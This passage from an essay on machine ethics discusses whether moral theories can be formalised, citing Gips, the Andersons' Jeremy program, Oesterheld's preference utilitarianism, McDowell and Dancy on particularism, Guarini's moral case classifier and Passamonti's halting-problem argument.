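Gips gives a good example of how trying to program a moral theory can expose what it leaves to the reader. The philosopher Bernard Gert proposed ten moral rules, such as "Don't kill", "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". He allowed people to break a rule only when an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing the violation. Gips thought this reasonable but tough to implement. Gert could reply that he was stating what makes an exception right and had never promised a decision procedure. But a programmer needs one, and Gert's clause contains no method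 for working out what such a person would advocate. A human reader fills the gap with her own moral judgement and may not notice that she has done so.

Contradictions can be harder to notice, especially in a long list of rules. Suppose a care robot has promised to give a resident a letter as soon as it arrives, and then learns that the letter will cause her pain. If "Keep your promise" and "Don't cause pain" both hold without exception, the robot must hand over the letter and must not hand it over. Ten rules make 45 pairs, any of which might conflict in some situation, and a program can search for these conflicts more thoroughly than a person can. A programmer also has a practical reason to remove them, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A machine that reasoned this way from inconsistent rules could derive any conclusion.

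Gips mentions the usual fix, which is to treat the rules as what W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty in the situation overrides it. This removes the contradiction but leaves the theory incomplete, since somebody must now say which duty is stronger. The Andersons thought consistency mattered more than completeness in a theory, and expected machines to help ethicists chiefly by revealing inconsistencies.

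The most ambitious hope is that formalising ethics will yield new principles. The Andersons' chief evidence is a program that learned a rule for when a health-care worker should challenge a patient's refusal, based on ethicists' verdicts on a few medical cases. They believed that nobody had stated this rule before. Allen describes a less definite gain in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about his work with Wallach. Thinking about ethics in computational terms led him to see duties, consequences and dispositions as separate dimensions of a decision, none of which always comes first. No agent has time to compute every consequence of an action, so a moral agent must also be disposed to react acceptably before the calculation is complete. Philosophers had noticed long before computers that people can't foresee everything, so the engineering may only have made a familiar point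 hard to ignore.

### The greatest good in numbers

Hidden assumptions are easiest to see in a calculation. The Andersons' program Jeremy multiplies the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure or displeasure and adds up the results. Suppose two care-home residents, Ada and Joan, share a room, and the staff can arrange one of two treats.

Under plan A, Ada's family would come to stay for three days. Ada would be delighted (+2), but there is only an even chance that they will come. Joan has to move to another room for two days while the staff get ready, which she will certainly find mildly unpleasant (−1). Under plan B, both women go on a day trip. Ada is certain to enjoy it mildly (+1), and there is an even chance that Joan will too (+1).

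| | Ada | Joan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | −1 × 2 × 1 = −2 | 1 |
| Plan B | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.5 |

Plan B produces more pleasure. Gips, however, wrote the consequentialist sum in a more general form:

value of a situation = the sum, over everyone, of (weight × well-being)

The Andersons' version is the special case in which every weight is 1. If the staff double Ada's weight, plan A scores 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 and plan B scores 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so plan A wins, even though nothing about the residents, the visit or the trip has changed. Telling the staff to do "the greatest good" therefore doesn't tell them which plan to choose, because the phrase doesn't specify how much each person's good counts.

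Gips describes several ways of making that decision. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, an altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight, and a utilitarian weights everyone equally. People concerned about justice might give more weight to those who are worse off, and most people probably give more to those they know. The staff might double Ada's weight because she is lonelier than Joan or because she is the manager's mother. The first reason is respectable and the second is favouritism, but the arithmetic is the same. The sum therefore shows that the staff have chosen a weighting, but they have to justify that choice on other grounds.

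Equal weights are not news to utilitarians, who have always said that everyone counts equally, but the formula also makes it possible to measure how much the verdict depends on the weights. If Ada's weight is w, plan A scores 3w − 2 and plan B scores w + 0.5. The plans tie when w is 1.25, so anyone who gives Ada's well-being more than 1.25 times the weight of Joan's should prefer plan A. The verdict also depends on the forecast. With equal weights, and a 60 per cent chance of the visit instead of 50, plan A scores 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 and beats plan B, which scores 1.5. Two members of staff who disagree about the plans can use the formula to find out whether they disagree about Ada's importance or about her family's reliability, which they could settle with a telephone call.

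Jeremy's scale of intensity contains an assumption that is easier to overlook. If −1 stands for mild displeasure and −2 for the worst there is, a day of agony counts the same as two days of mild annoyance. Hardly any utilitarian believes this. The Andersons offered the scale only as an example, and a programmer could easily widen it. But she would then have to say how many days of annoyance are as bad as a day of agony, which people who speak of balancing pleasure against pain seldom do.

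Gips saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" in predicting people's well-being in units that anyone could add or even compare. He also asked who should have a weight in the first place, and whether that included people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots.

### Explication and idealisation

Philosophers outside machine ethics have long disagreed about how much a formal account may leave out. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. He required the new concept to resemble the old one, though it need not match it perfectly, and to be precise, fruitful and as simple as those aims allow. Temperature, for example, is an exact replacement for warmth. It leaves out that metal feels colder than wood in the same room, and scientists find it more useful for that reason. Dutilh Novaes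 (2015), in *Formal Methods in Philosophy*, lists excerpts from Carnap's book among four texts on formal methods for an anthology on philosophical method.

Hannes Leitgeb includes obligation and value among the concepts that formal methods can help philosophers explicate. His model is the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth for a wide range of formal languages. If obligation can be explicated like truth or warmth, the charge of reduction is much weaker, because nobody expects an explication to preserve everything in the ordinary concept.

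P. F. Strawson objected that explication, which replaces an ordinary concept with a more exact one, changes the subject. Someone puzzled by an ordinary concept wants to understand that concept, and a more exact one doesn't help her. The objection seems especially serious in ethics, because a woman who wonders whether she wronged her mother is not asking about a technical substitute for wronging. Defenders of formal models can accept this and still learn from the models if the exact concept stays close enough to the ordinary one for the inference they want to test.

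The philosopher and logician Sven Ove Hansson holds in *Formalization* (2009) that a formal representation always results from idealisation, the deliberate simplification of something in order to understand part of it. An idealisation may just leave some things out, or it may distort what remains. For instance, moral philosophers commonly use "ought", "duty" and "obligation" interchangeably, but ordinary speakers sometimes accept only one of these words in a sentence. A nurse ought to sit for a while with a lonely resident at the end of her shift, but many people would hesitate to say that she has an obligation to do so. A logician who uses one symbol for all three words can't express that hesitation.

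Philosophers who write in ordinary prose make the same merger, so they are open to the same criticism. Logicians at least make the merger visible by using a single symbol. But this helps only if somebody discusses what the symbol leaves out, and Hansson thought too few logicians did. In *Formalization in Philosophy*, Hansson (2000) called formalised philosophy "an endangered speciality". He urged its practitioners to give up their enigmatic style and write openly about the problematic relationship between their models and the concepts that prompted them.

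Timothy Williamson is more confident. In *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* (2018), he points out that much progress in science consists of replacing simplified models with better ones, and argues that philosophers have underestimated their own progress because they have not seen it this way. On this view, a counterexample to Jeremy's formula may be a reason to build a better formula, just as the problem of unjust distribution is a reason to add weights.

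Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that machine ethicists will learn about morality in this way. Luthra reports their view that moral theory alone can't explain how people behave morally, because evolution, emotion and circumstances also shape behaviour. She replies that building moral machines would at least contribute to the understanding of ethical theory, and suggests that researchers could try adding emotions to their machines to see what changes. Her reply concedes a good deal. A psychologist who wants to know why people help strangers will learn little from Jeremy. But the argument for formal models needs only her claim about ethical theory, because it concerns what moral views imply, not why people hold them or fail to live up to them.

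### Preferences in a grid of cells

Caspar Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) addresses the question of whose preferences count. Preference utilitarians hold that people should do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone concerned. Earlier formal versions, including Gips's sum and one by the economist John Harsanyi, begin with a list of agents and a number for how well each one fares. The physical world has no such list, so someone has to specify which arrangements of matter have preferences and what those preferences are.

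Oesterheld posed the problem in a very simple physical world, a cellular automaton. In its familiar form, this is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, such as black or white. At each step, a fixed rule determines the next state of the whole grid. Oesterheld defines a cellular automaton as a set of cells, a finite set of states, and a function that maps each state of the world to the next. A "structure" is a pattern on a finite group of cells, and a "history" is the sequence of world states from the beginning onwards. Nothing in the grid is labelled as an agent, so a utilitarian looking at it cannot rely on her habit of recognising people.

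He then needed a way to ascribe goals to patterns. Dennett had proposed what he called the intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with goals. Oesterheld reversed the direction and inferred the goals from the thing. He represented a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history, and asked how probable it is that someone who chose this structure was trying to maximise that function. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

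P(goal | structure) = P(structure | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(structure)

P(goal) is the prior probability, or how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the structure. P(structure | goal) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would pick this structure. P(structure) is the overall probability of the structure across all goals.

A thermostat shows how the theorem works, using invented numbers. Suppose there are only two candidates: keeping a room at 20 degrees, with a prior probability of 10 per cent, and complete indifference, with a prior probability of 90 per cent. Someone who wanted a steady 20 degrees would choose this arrangement of parts one time in 100. Someone indifferent, who might as well choose any arrangement, would choose it one time in 10,000. Multiplying each prior by the chance of that choice gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for the steady temperature and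 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 for indifference, so the probability of the first goal is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.00009), or about 92 per cent. The theorem also explains why an observer should not ascribe the goal of increasing disorder to every object. Disorder tends to increase whatever the structure, so someone with that goal would have little reason to choose one structure over another.

The rest is addition. A structure's welfare is the value that each possible goal assigns to the history, multiplied by the probability that the structure has that goal, and summed over all goals:

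welfare of a structure = the sum, over all goals, of P(goal | structure) × value of the history for that goal

Total welfare is the sum of these figures over every structure at every moment of the history. Oesterheld included every structure, so he did not need a test for life or consciousness. He relied on the theorem to ascribe almost no preferences to patterns that don't seem to be aiming at anything.

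### What the formula leaves open

The result depends on prior probabilities that Oesterheld did not fully specify and regards as ultimately subjective. Lowering the prior probability of the thermostat's goal from 10 per cent to 1 per cent reduces its final probability from 92 per cent to about 50 per cent. He suggests giving lower priors to goals that take more symbols to describe in a programming language, but the choice of language can affect which goals have short descriptions. Calculating the other probability, that a rational chooser would pick a given structure, requires a theory of rational choice, and decision theorists disagree about which theory is right.

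Comparison between individuals is also unsettled. Doubling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, because it still ranks every history and every gamble in the same order, but the doubled function counts twice as much in a sum. The choice of scale therefore has the same effect as Gips's weights, and the staff's problem with Ada and Joan arises again for every pair of structures in the universe. Oesterheld states the difficulty and sets it aside, hoping that it is fair enough to determine everyone's function by the same method. Counting may also be unequal because the sum covers every finite group of cells. A pattern and the same pattern without one of its cells are separate structures, so a single creature may enter the total many times.

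The sums may also have infinitely many terms, since a history has no last moment and the grid may have no edge. Some infinite sums grow without limit, and others have a total that depends on the order of the terms. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … comes to about 0.69, but the same terms come to about 0.35 if two negative terms follow each positive one. If welfare behaves like this, the value of a history depends on the order in which individuals are counted, and no moral principle settles that order. Oesterheld proposes to compare two histories by subtracting one sum from the other term by term and adding up the differences. This works in many cases, and where it fails, he thinks the histories may be incomparable or roughly equally good.

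Even with all of this settled, nobody could run the formula. His suggested priors are incomputable, so no program could calculate them exactly, however long it ran, and applying the formula to the real world would require information about every particle. Oesterheld acknowledges that this makes the theory hard to evaluate as ethics. For instance, he couldn't check whether trivial agents with trivial preferences would dominate the total. His work therefore can't provide the surprises that Dennett valued, which come from watching a model run, but it does provide the kind of knowledge that Gips hoped for. A person can call herself a preference utilitarian without asking whether a thermostat has preferences, or what makes her wishes and her neighbour's comparable, but she has to consider both questions to write down the sum.

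### Whether formality can choose a theory

Oesterheld drew a bolder conclusion in a companion text, originally written as part of the paper, on the website Reducing Suffering. He argued that the demand for formality helps people choose an ethical theory because it forces them to discard intuitions that would make the theory incoherent.

Oesterheld mainly criticised duty-based theories, whose supporters distinguish killing from letting die, and intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. Yet even they condemn raising an arm and bending a finger only when the hand holds a gun pointed at somebody, so they identify the act partly by its consequences. They then need a rule for which consequences belong to the act and which are only indirect, and Oesterheld doubted that anyone could state such a rule precisely for every kind of agent. He also rejected hedonism, the view that only pleasure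 and pain matter, because he saw no way to define pleasure for an arbitrary agent without appealing to its preferences. He considered preference utilitarianism relatively convenient to formalise.

But being easy to formalise is not evidence that a theory is true. Egoism is easier to formalise than any kind of utilitarianism, since all the weights but one are zero. Gips remarked that this "eases the calculations" but doesn't make for a pleasant person. Gips also imposed the same demand as Oesterheld but reached the opposite result. He thought that consequentialist theories only looked scientific, because of the problem of measurement, and that duty-based theories like Gert's offered more hope. How easy a theory is to formalise depends on the purpose, and theirs differed. Gips was thinking of a robot that somebody might build, which would need the measurements, while Oesterheld wanted a definition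 that would hold in any physical world and was prepared to leave it incomputable.

Oesterheld's argument is more plausible as a test for incoherence. If nobody can state a theory without contradiction, that is a good reason to doubt it. But a distinction can be vague without being incoherent, like the distinction between red and orange, and a failure to make it exact may only reflect the tools available. In the small world of Dargasz's bridge, the rule against pushing people in is perfectly distinct from the rule about rescuing them. This doesn't refute Oesterheld, who wanted a definition that would work everywhere, whereas Dargasz could decide what counted as a push. Preference utilitarianism hasn't met that standard either, because its priors are unspecified and its sums may depend on the order of counting.

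Oesterheld's best defence is that he was not looking for moral truth. He rejects moral realism and compares ethics to mathematics a century ago, when mathematicians found that assumptions they had taken for granted led to paradoxes and responded by stating their axioms explicitly. He would like people to look for moral axioms that everyone could accept. If people choose an ethics rather than discover one, precision may be a legitimate reason for the choice. However, the simplest principle of set theory, that every property determines a set, turned out to be contradictory, and the axioms that replaced it are more complicated. Mathematicians adopted those axioms largely because they avoided the known paradoxes and preserved the mathematics that people already relied on. By analogy, moral axioms would have to preserve most of the moral judgements people are confident in, and a very precise theory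 could fail to do that.

Critics of a machine with a fixed ethics often describe an outcome it might bring about, such as a dictatorship or the killing of one person to provide organs for others, and add that nobody wants that. Oesterheld answers that if nobody wants it, a machine that follows preference utilitarianism will not do it. This is persuasive in ordinary prose, because the reader takes "nobody" to mean no person. But the formal version attributes preferences in some degree to every structure in the world, and Oesterheld admits that the trivial ones might outweigh the rest. The sum of preferences could then favour an outcome that every person objects to.

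## The objection that morality cannot be written down as rules

Gips and Oesterheld disagreed about which moral theory could be made exact, but both expected that at least one could. Many philosophers doubt this and hold that morality is not codifiable, meaning that no finite set of principles, applied mechanically, gives the right answer in every case. If they are right, even a better formula than Jeremy's would fail in some cases.

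### McDowell, Aristotle and "add 2"

The best-known version of this objection comes from the philosopher John McDowell, who starts with the good person rather than with rules in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell compares this sensitivity to perception. It has to include more than gentleness towards people's feelings, because a kind person must also see when the important fact is that somebody else has a right.

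McDowell rejects one natural explanation of this reliability, that the good person knows some general principles, observes the facts and deduces what to do. A nurse reasoning this way might think that she should accept a competent refusal unless the danger is serious, that this refusal is competent and the danger slight, and that she should therefore accept it. McDowell thinks no adult's moral outlook fits this pattern completely. However subtle the code, he writes, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong even to the person who wrote it. She need not have changed her mind, because the code never captured everything she thought.

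Suppose the care-home robot follows the nurse's rule, and a resident refuses a tablet because she wrongly believes the home is running out and wants her neighbour to have it. She understands her illness and the danger is slight, so the robot accepts her refusal. Almost anyone would first tell her that there are plenty of tablets. The designers can add a clause about mistaken generosity, but on McDowell's view the amended code will also go wrong in some cases.

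He takes the idea from Aristotle, who held that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. It seems to conflict with another common belief, described in *Can Machines Act Ethically?* (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, 2025), that acting rationally requires acting consistently. It is hard to see how anyone could be consistent without following something like a rule. If the nurse has no rule, perhaps her verdicts are just a series of reactions.

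McDowell calls this belief a prejudice and argues against it with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has been told to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is still doing the same thing. His answers up to 1000 fit both the ordinary rule and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". Even if he had said earlier that he was adding 2 each time, that would not have shown which rule he was following, since he might have understood those words differently. The evidence that a person has grasped a rule is always finite, so it cannot cover the endlessly many cases to which the rule applies.

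McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that pupils will write 1002. In his view, this confidence rests on human beings' shared sense of what is similar to what, and imagining a rule at work inside the pupil's head adds nothing to it. If even arithmetic depends on shared reactions, the nurse's dependence on them is no reason to call her inconsistent.

This answers an objection to McDowell's view, but it doesn't show that morality is uncodifiable. "Add 2" is as codifiable as anything, and a pocket calculator continues the series correctly. McDowell himself notes that mathematics, unlike ethics, has no hard cases that argument cannot settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that if rules can't fully capture any use of concepts, morality is not special. A follower of Kant could "sleep easily" if his supreme principle turned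 out to be no worse off than a basic rule of logic.

McDowell's direct support for uncodifiability is therefore mostly an appeal to experience, since he says that codification should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye". People who propose moral codes do keep meeting cases that their codes handle badly, but this doesn't show how often a good code would fail. That experience also concerns a person's whole moral outlook, not one job in one building. If ten yes-or-no questions described every refusal of tablets, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, and a team of nurses could, given time, write down a verdict for each. McDowell could naturally reply that an eleventh question will turn up. The table would then need 2,048 entries, and the nurses still couldn't know whether the list of questions was complete.

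He also denies that anyone could rank moral concerns in advance for every situation. Dargasz's simulated rescuer, which kept pushing people off the bridge for rescues that would probably fail, illustrates the danger. That flaw was easy to describe once seen, and a rule that took account of the odds might remove it. But McDowell claims that the rules would always need further repairs.

### Reasons that change direction

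Ross had already given up on exceptionless rules about what to do, but he thought that certain features, such as keeping a promise, always count in an action's favour. Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent particularist, rejects this claim too. He argues for holism about reasons, the view that a feature that is a reason for acting in one case may be no reason, or a reason against acting, in another.

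The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates holism with the example of a funny remark. That a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. A joke may cheer up a gloomy dinner table, but the same joke at a funeral may be worse because it is funny. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Jackson 2016) retells another example, from Dancy. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if he stole it.

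Dancy distinguishes a reason from the circumstances that affect it. An appreciative audience enables the humour to be a reason, offensiveness can defeat it, and an overly sombre mood can intensify it. Some philosophers would prefer to treat all these circumstances as parts of one larger reason that always counts the same way. But a reason made up of so many facts might hardly ever recur.

However, holism does not imply that morality is uncodifiable. For example, a rule could count the funniness of a remark as a reason to make it if the listener would enjoy it, as a reason not to if it would humiliate someone, and otherwise as no reason at all. Funniness can then count for or against a remark, but the rule is finite and a program could apply it. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Even if he is right, this matters more to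 a philosopher who wants to explain morality than to an engineer, who can use an accidental regularity as long as it is reliable.

To show that morality can't be codified, a particularist also has to deny that any finite rule leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. Selim Berker argues that this denial undermines the idea of a reason. We normally understand "it would relieve her pain" as counting in favour of an action because we have some idea of how it combines with other considerations to make the action right. If the way reasons combine can't be stated, it becomes unclear what "counting in favour" means. Particularists could answer that people understand the phrase well enough from examples, as they do many words they can't define, but they would then have little to say to someone who asks how the reasons led to the verdict.

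A milder version of particularism allows that some moral principles may exist, but denies that rational moral thought depends on them. The encyclopedia's older entry, *Moral Particularism*, considers this perhaps the strongest defensible version. On this view, principles are at best crutches, which a morally sensitive person wouldn't need and which might lead her astray. This position is easier to defend, but it is a much weaker objection to machine ethics, because a robot is not a morally sensitive person and may need principles.

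### From moral codes to computer code

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned uncodifiability into an argument against autonomous weapons. Their argument runs as follows:

- a machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable;
- moral judgement is not codifiable;
- so machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

They meant this to hold for all future machines, however advanced. They accepted that a weapon might still make fewer mistakes than a soldier in finding targets or reacting in time, and that this could outweigh their objection. They also argued separately that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

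Every program is a list of exact instructions, but those instructions need not be moral principles, so the premise about machines is less obvious than it looks. The philosopher Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network to classify killings, points out that such networks follow rules for adjusting connections and calculating outputs, but that these are not moral rules. Programs also recognise faces, although nobody can write down the rules by which people do it.

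The argument therefore needs "codifiable" to mean the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both plausible. If it means that people could state the principles, the premise about machines is false, or at least unproved, because a machine might acquire good judgement from examples. If it means only that some finite program could produce the right verdicts, the premise about machines holds, but McDowell has not shown that morality is uncodifiable in that sense. He even allows that a physiological mechanism might explain why people continue a number series as they do, and a program that reproduced this mechanism would not need a statement of the principle.

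Purves and his colleagues relied partly on Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. His argument was a serious objection to programs whose designers wrote out everything the machine knew, but is less serious for trained networks. Even if morality cannot be written down as rules, a trained program might still judge well, though this doesn't show that it would.

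Their other premise, that moral judgement cannot be codified, has support beyond the small number of particularists. Purves and his colleagues cite defenders of moral principles, including the utilitarian John Stuart Mill and Ross, who agreed that people need judgement to apply them. But this is a weaker claim than that there are no adequate principles, and some philosophers think the stronger claim can't be true.

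### Learning "right" from a few examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how moral judgements respond to information. Somebody judges an action wrong on learning that it broke a promise, then judges it right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life. If she later learns that many more people died as a result, she returns to her first verdict. At each step, her judgement changes because of a fact that anyone could describe without moral language.

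One argument against particularism is based on how people learn to use the word "right". Children hear it applied to a limited number of actions and then apply it to new ones, and other speakers mostly agree with them. If right actions had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, children could not have learned this from the examples. According to this argument, right actions must therefore share a pattern, and particularists are wrong to deny it.

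*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) discusses a related argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. They argue that a word applies to things because of how those things are, so a moral word cannot apply to actions that have no natural feature in common. Particularists who think that right actions have no such feature in common call them "shapeless".

Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that two actions can't differ morally without differing in some other way. It follows that one could in principle list every possible situation with its moral verdict, and the list would be a kind of pattern. But philosophers on both sides don't count the list as a moral principle, because it would contain too much irrelevant detail and explain nothing. The argument from learning is stronger than this one, because it requires a pattern small enough for a child to learn, which the list is not.

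Dancy replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), published before the final version of the challenge. He accepted that people acquire moral concepts from instances but denied that they must believe in principles to recognise the similarities between those instances. He suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules.

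McDowell also had an answer, based on how pupils learn from examples. Teachers show a pupil a few cases and discuss them, and she somehow judges new cases correctly. Anyone who thinks she is following a hidden formula must add that she guessed it from those few cases, although her teachers could not state it themselves. McDowell thinks this makes her achievement more mysterious. He suggests instead that such teaching can refine people's sense of which cases are similar when they share a common nature and way of life.

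Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend principles, consider wise people rather than children. They argue that anyone who could judge reliably in every kind of new situation would have to rely, at least implicitly, on a full set of exceptionless principles. Mark Schroeder objects that this assumes too much wisdom, and people with good judgment about their patients can indeed have poor judgment about their families. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) adds that explaining how Jane knows that a particular act is right is a separate, easier task that a particularist can manage.

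These replies show that learners don't need a principle they could state, but they don't rule out a pattern. A finite creature that judges new cases well must have something finite in it that makes this possible, even if nobody can put it into words. A machine could therefore conceivably learn morality, though this doesn't guarantee that morality can be written down as a code.

### Jack, Jill and the neural network

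Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by building the Moral Case Classifier, which he described in several papers, including one in 2013. It is a small recurrent neural network, meaning it reuses some of its earlier results in later steps. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units that store a copy of the hidden units' values, and one output unit.

In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. The description may include any of six motives and eight consequences, such as self-defence, revenge or the suffering of many innocent people. The network receives a case one phrase at a time. For "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", it processes "Jill", stores the result, then processes "kills" together with that result, and so on. Guarini trained it to output 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one. Training worked far better when he supplied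 a target after each part of a case than when he waited for the end.

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others, including cases modelled on a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, kidnappers connect you to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compared this with pregnancy after rape. In the training cases, letting someone die to escape a burden that others had imposed was permissible, but killing for the same purpose was not. The network extended this distinction to the test cases, classifying all 33 killings of this kind as impermissible and all 33 instances of letting die as permissible.

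The network had learned this without being given a moral rule, as Dancy hoped, but Guarini did not think the result supported particularism. He tested it on "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, and it classified the act as impermissible, although he had never trained it on such a bare case. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input but kept the escape from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. The network seemed to count killing against an act and escaping a burden in its favour.

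A holist could still say that the two features count separately when they are apart but form an indivisible whole when they occur together. Guarini looked for evidence in the network's 24 hidden units. Their values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, where cases that the network treats as similar lie close together. Killing, revenge and innocent suffering generally moved a case towards the impermissible end of the direction in which the points varied most, while self-defence and escape from an imposed burden moved it the other way.

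He also found that one case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, using a distance measure that accounts for the spread of each group. Yet the network's final output for it was "impermissible". Guarini attributes this to escaping the burden outweighing killing in the hidden units, and the connections to the output then reversing this. Something similar might happen in a person who rejects Thomson's conclusion about abortion but still feels the pull of her comparison. That pull is hard to explain if the features contribute only as a whole.

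Guarini describes what the network learned as contributory standards, such as "killing counts against an action". These standards fix whether a feature counts for or against an action, but not how much. Planning, for example, may make a killing worse when bank robbers do it, but less bad when soldiers in a just war plan carefully to keep the killing from getting out of hand. A standard is useful in reasoning only if it is "surveyable", meaning short enough for someone to use as a premise. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he also doubts that Dancy can explain how one case can be more similar to a second than to a third.

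In earlier work with such networks, Guarini gave another reason for keeping principles. The network classifies cases but can't revise its classifications. People often revise theirs by comparing two cases that are alike in all but one respect. Someone who permits letting the violinist die but forbids killing him has to ask whether the difference between killing and letting die matters. If she decides that it does, she has accepted something like a contributory standard. A particularist could answer that the difference matters here and perhaps nowhere else, but then the comparison doesn't help her with the next case.

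The experiment is good evidence that a program can learn moral distinctions from examples without being given principles, but weaker evidence about the structure of morality. Guarini chose the verdicts, and a network trained on verdicts that follow a tidy pattern will probably reflect that pattern. He also chose the descriptions, so when the network received the phrase "freedom from an imposed burden", a person had already picked out the fact that mattered. McDowell thought no set of rules could supply that part of moral judgement.

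### Principles with room for exceptions

Contributory standards do not determine what to do when they conflict, so they are not a code of the kind McDowell attacked. Several philosophers have tried to provide more guidance by building the possibility of exceptions into the principles.

The simplest way to handle exceptions is to write them into the rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of replacing "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Particularists reply that it is still the facts of the case that make a killing wrong or permissible, even when the principle gives the same verdict. That may be true, but it is no objection to using the principle. The greater difficulty is that the list of exceptions may be endless.

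Richard Holton avoids the list by adding the clause "that's it". On his account, if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong. The clause means that no other moral principle overrides this one, given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say instead that lying is wrong in normal or privileged conditions. Their version covers cases in which another principle overrides the rule, such as lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, and cases in which the rule has lost its point, such as a game that depends on bluffing.

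This is a very plausible account of what people mean by "lying is wrong". We say that mosquitoes carry West Nile virus without supposing that most of them do. A programmer, however, has to turn the hedge into something a machine can check. She could implement "that's it" by having the machine search its other principles for one that applies. But Holton himself thinks that no finite set of principles explains every moral truth, so the search could find nothing when an overriding principle exists but nobody has written it down. For Lance and Little's version, the machine would have to recognise when a rule has lost its point. The hedge saves the principle by relying on judgement about when it applies, much as Gert relied on an impartial rational person.

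### The halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Massimo Passamonti (2024) tries to show mathematically that one kind of machine, the explicit ethical agent that infers its principles from data, cannot be a moral agent. He relies on a theorem that grew out of Alan Turing's work in 1936.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. No program can do this correctly every time. If some program, H, could, then someone could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of a program and use H to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text. If H's answer was yes, D would run for ever, and if it was no, D would halt. When given its own text, D would therefore run for ever if H's answer was that D halts, and halt if H's answer was that D runs for ever. H would be wrong either way, so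 H cannot exist.

Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned three commitments: to destroy military targets, to minimise harm to bystanders and to respect international law. After the drone decides to strike an airbase, civilians gather beside the target. The drone must work out whether striking is still consistent with its commitments, and it continues with the strike until it reaches a new decision. Passamonti then imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. He argues that such a machine is impossible by Turing's theorem. The drone might therefore kill the civilians because it never stopped calculating, and he concludes that an agent that can't be relied on to decide in every situation is not a moral agent.

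The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. It rules out a single checker that works for every possible program, but one can still prove that a particular program always halts. Jeremy multiplies and adds a finite list of numbers and then stops. Guarini's network needs roughly 800 multiplications per phrase, regardless of the phrase or what the network has learned, so it finishes a four-phrase case after about 3,200. Passamonti argues that because a learned system's knowledge is inscrutable, nobody can tell which decisions it will complete. But the number of steps in a network like this one depends on the layout of its units, which is easy to see.

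Engineers can also guarantee an answer by setting a time limit. A drone choosing between striking and aborting can abort if it has not finished in two seconds. The danger in Passamonti's story comes from the designers' choice to let the strike go ahead by default. If he objects that stopping at a deadline isn't deciding, the same objection applies to people who run out of time and fall back on a cautious habit. He gives no evidence for his claim that a human operator would always reach a decision.

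The theorem would apply to some moral problems. If a machine could hold any commitments expressible in ordinary predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some", no procedure could always determine whether they were consistent. Designers would have to restrict the language or accept that the check sometimes fails. Passamonti concedes that many of the drone's decisions may be computable, and he leaves open whether his argument extends to machines with principles written by people. Turing's theorem, however, applies to both written and learned programs. For actual machines, the more pressing worry is that a calculation would eventually finish, but too late to be useful.

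### What survives at each grade of strictness

A precisely worded moral theory can survive McDowell's objection if its supporters offer it as a criterion of rightness and not as a decision procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a criterion to "buy low and sell high", which explains success on the stock market but is useless as advice. A utilitarian can agree that no handbook would tell a nurse what to do in every case, and still hold that the best action is the one with the best results. To refute her, a critic needs a case in which the action with the best results is plainly wrong, and the general claim that codes fail doesn't supply one.

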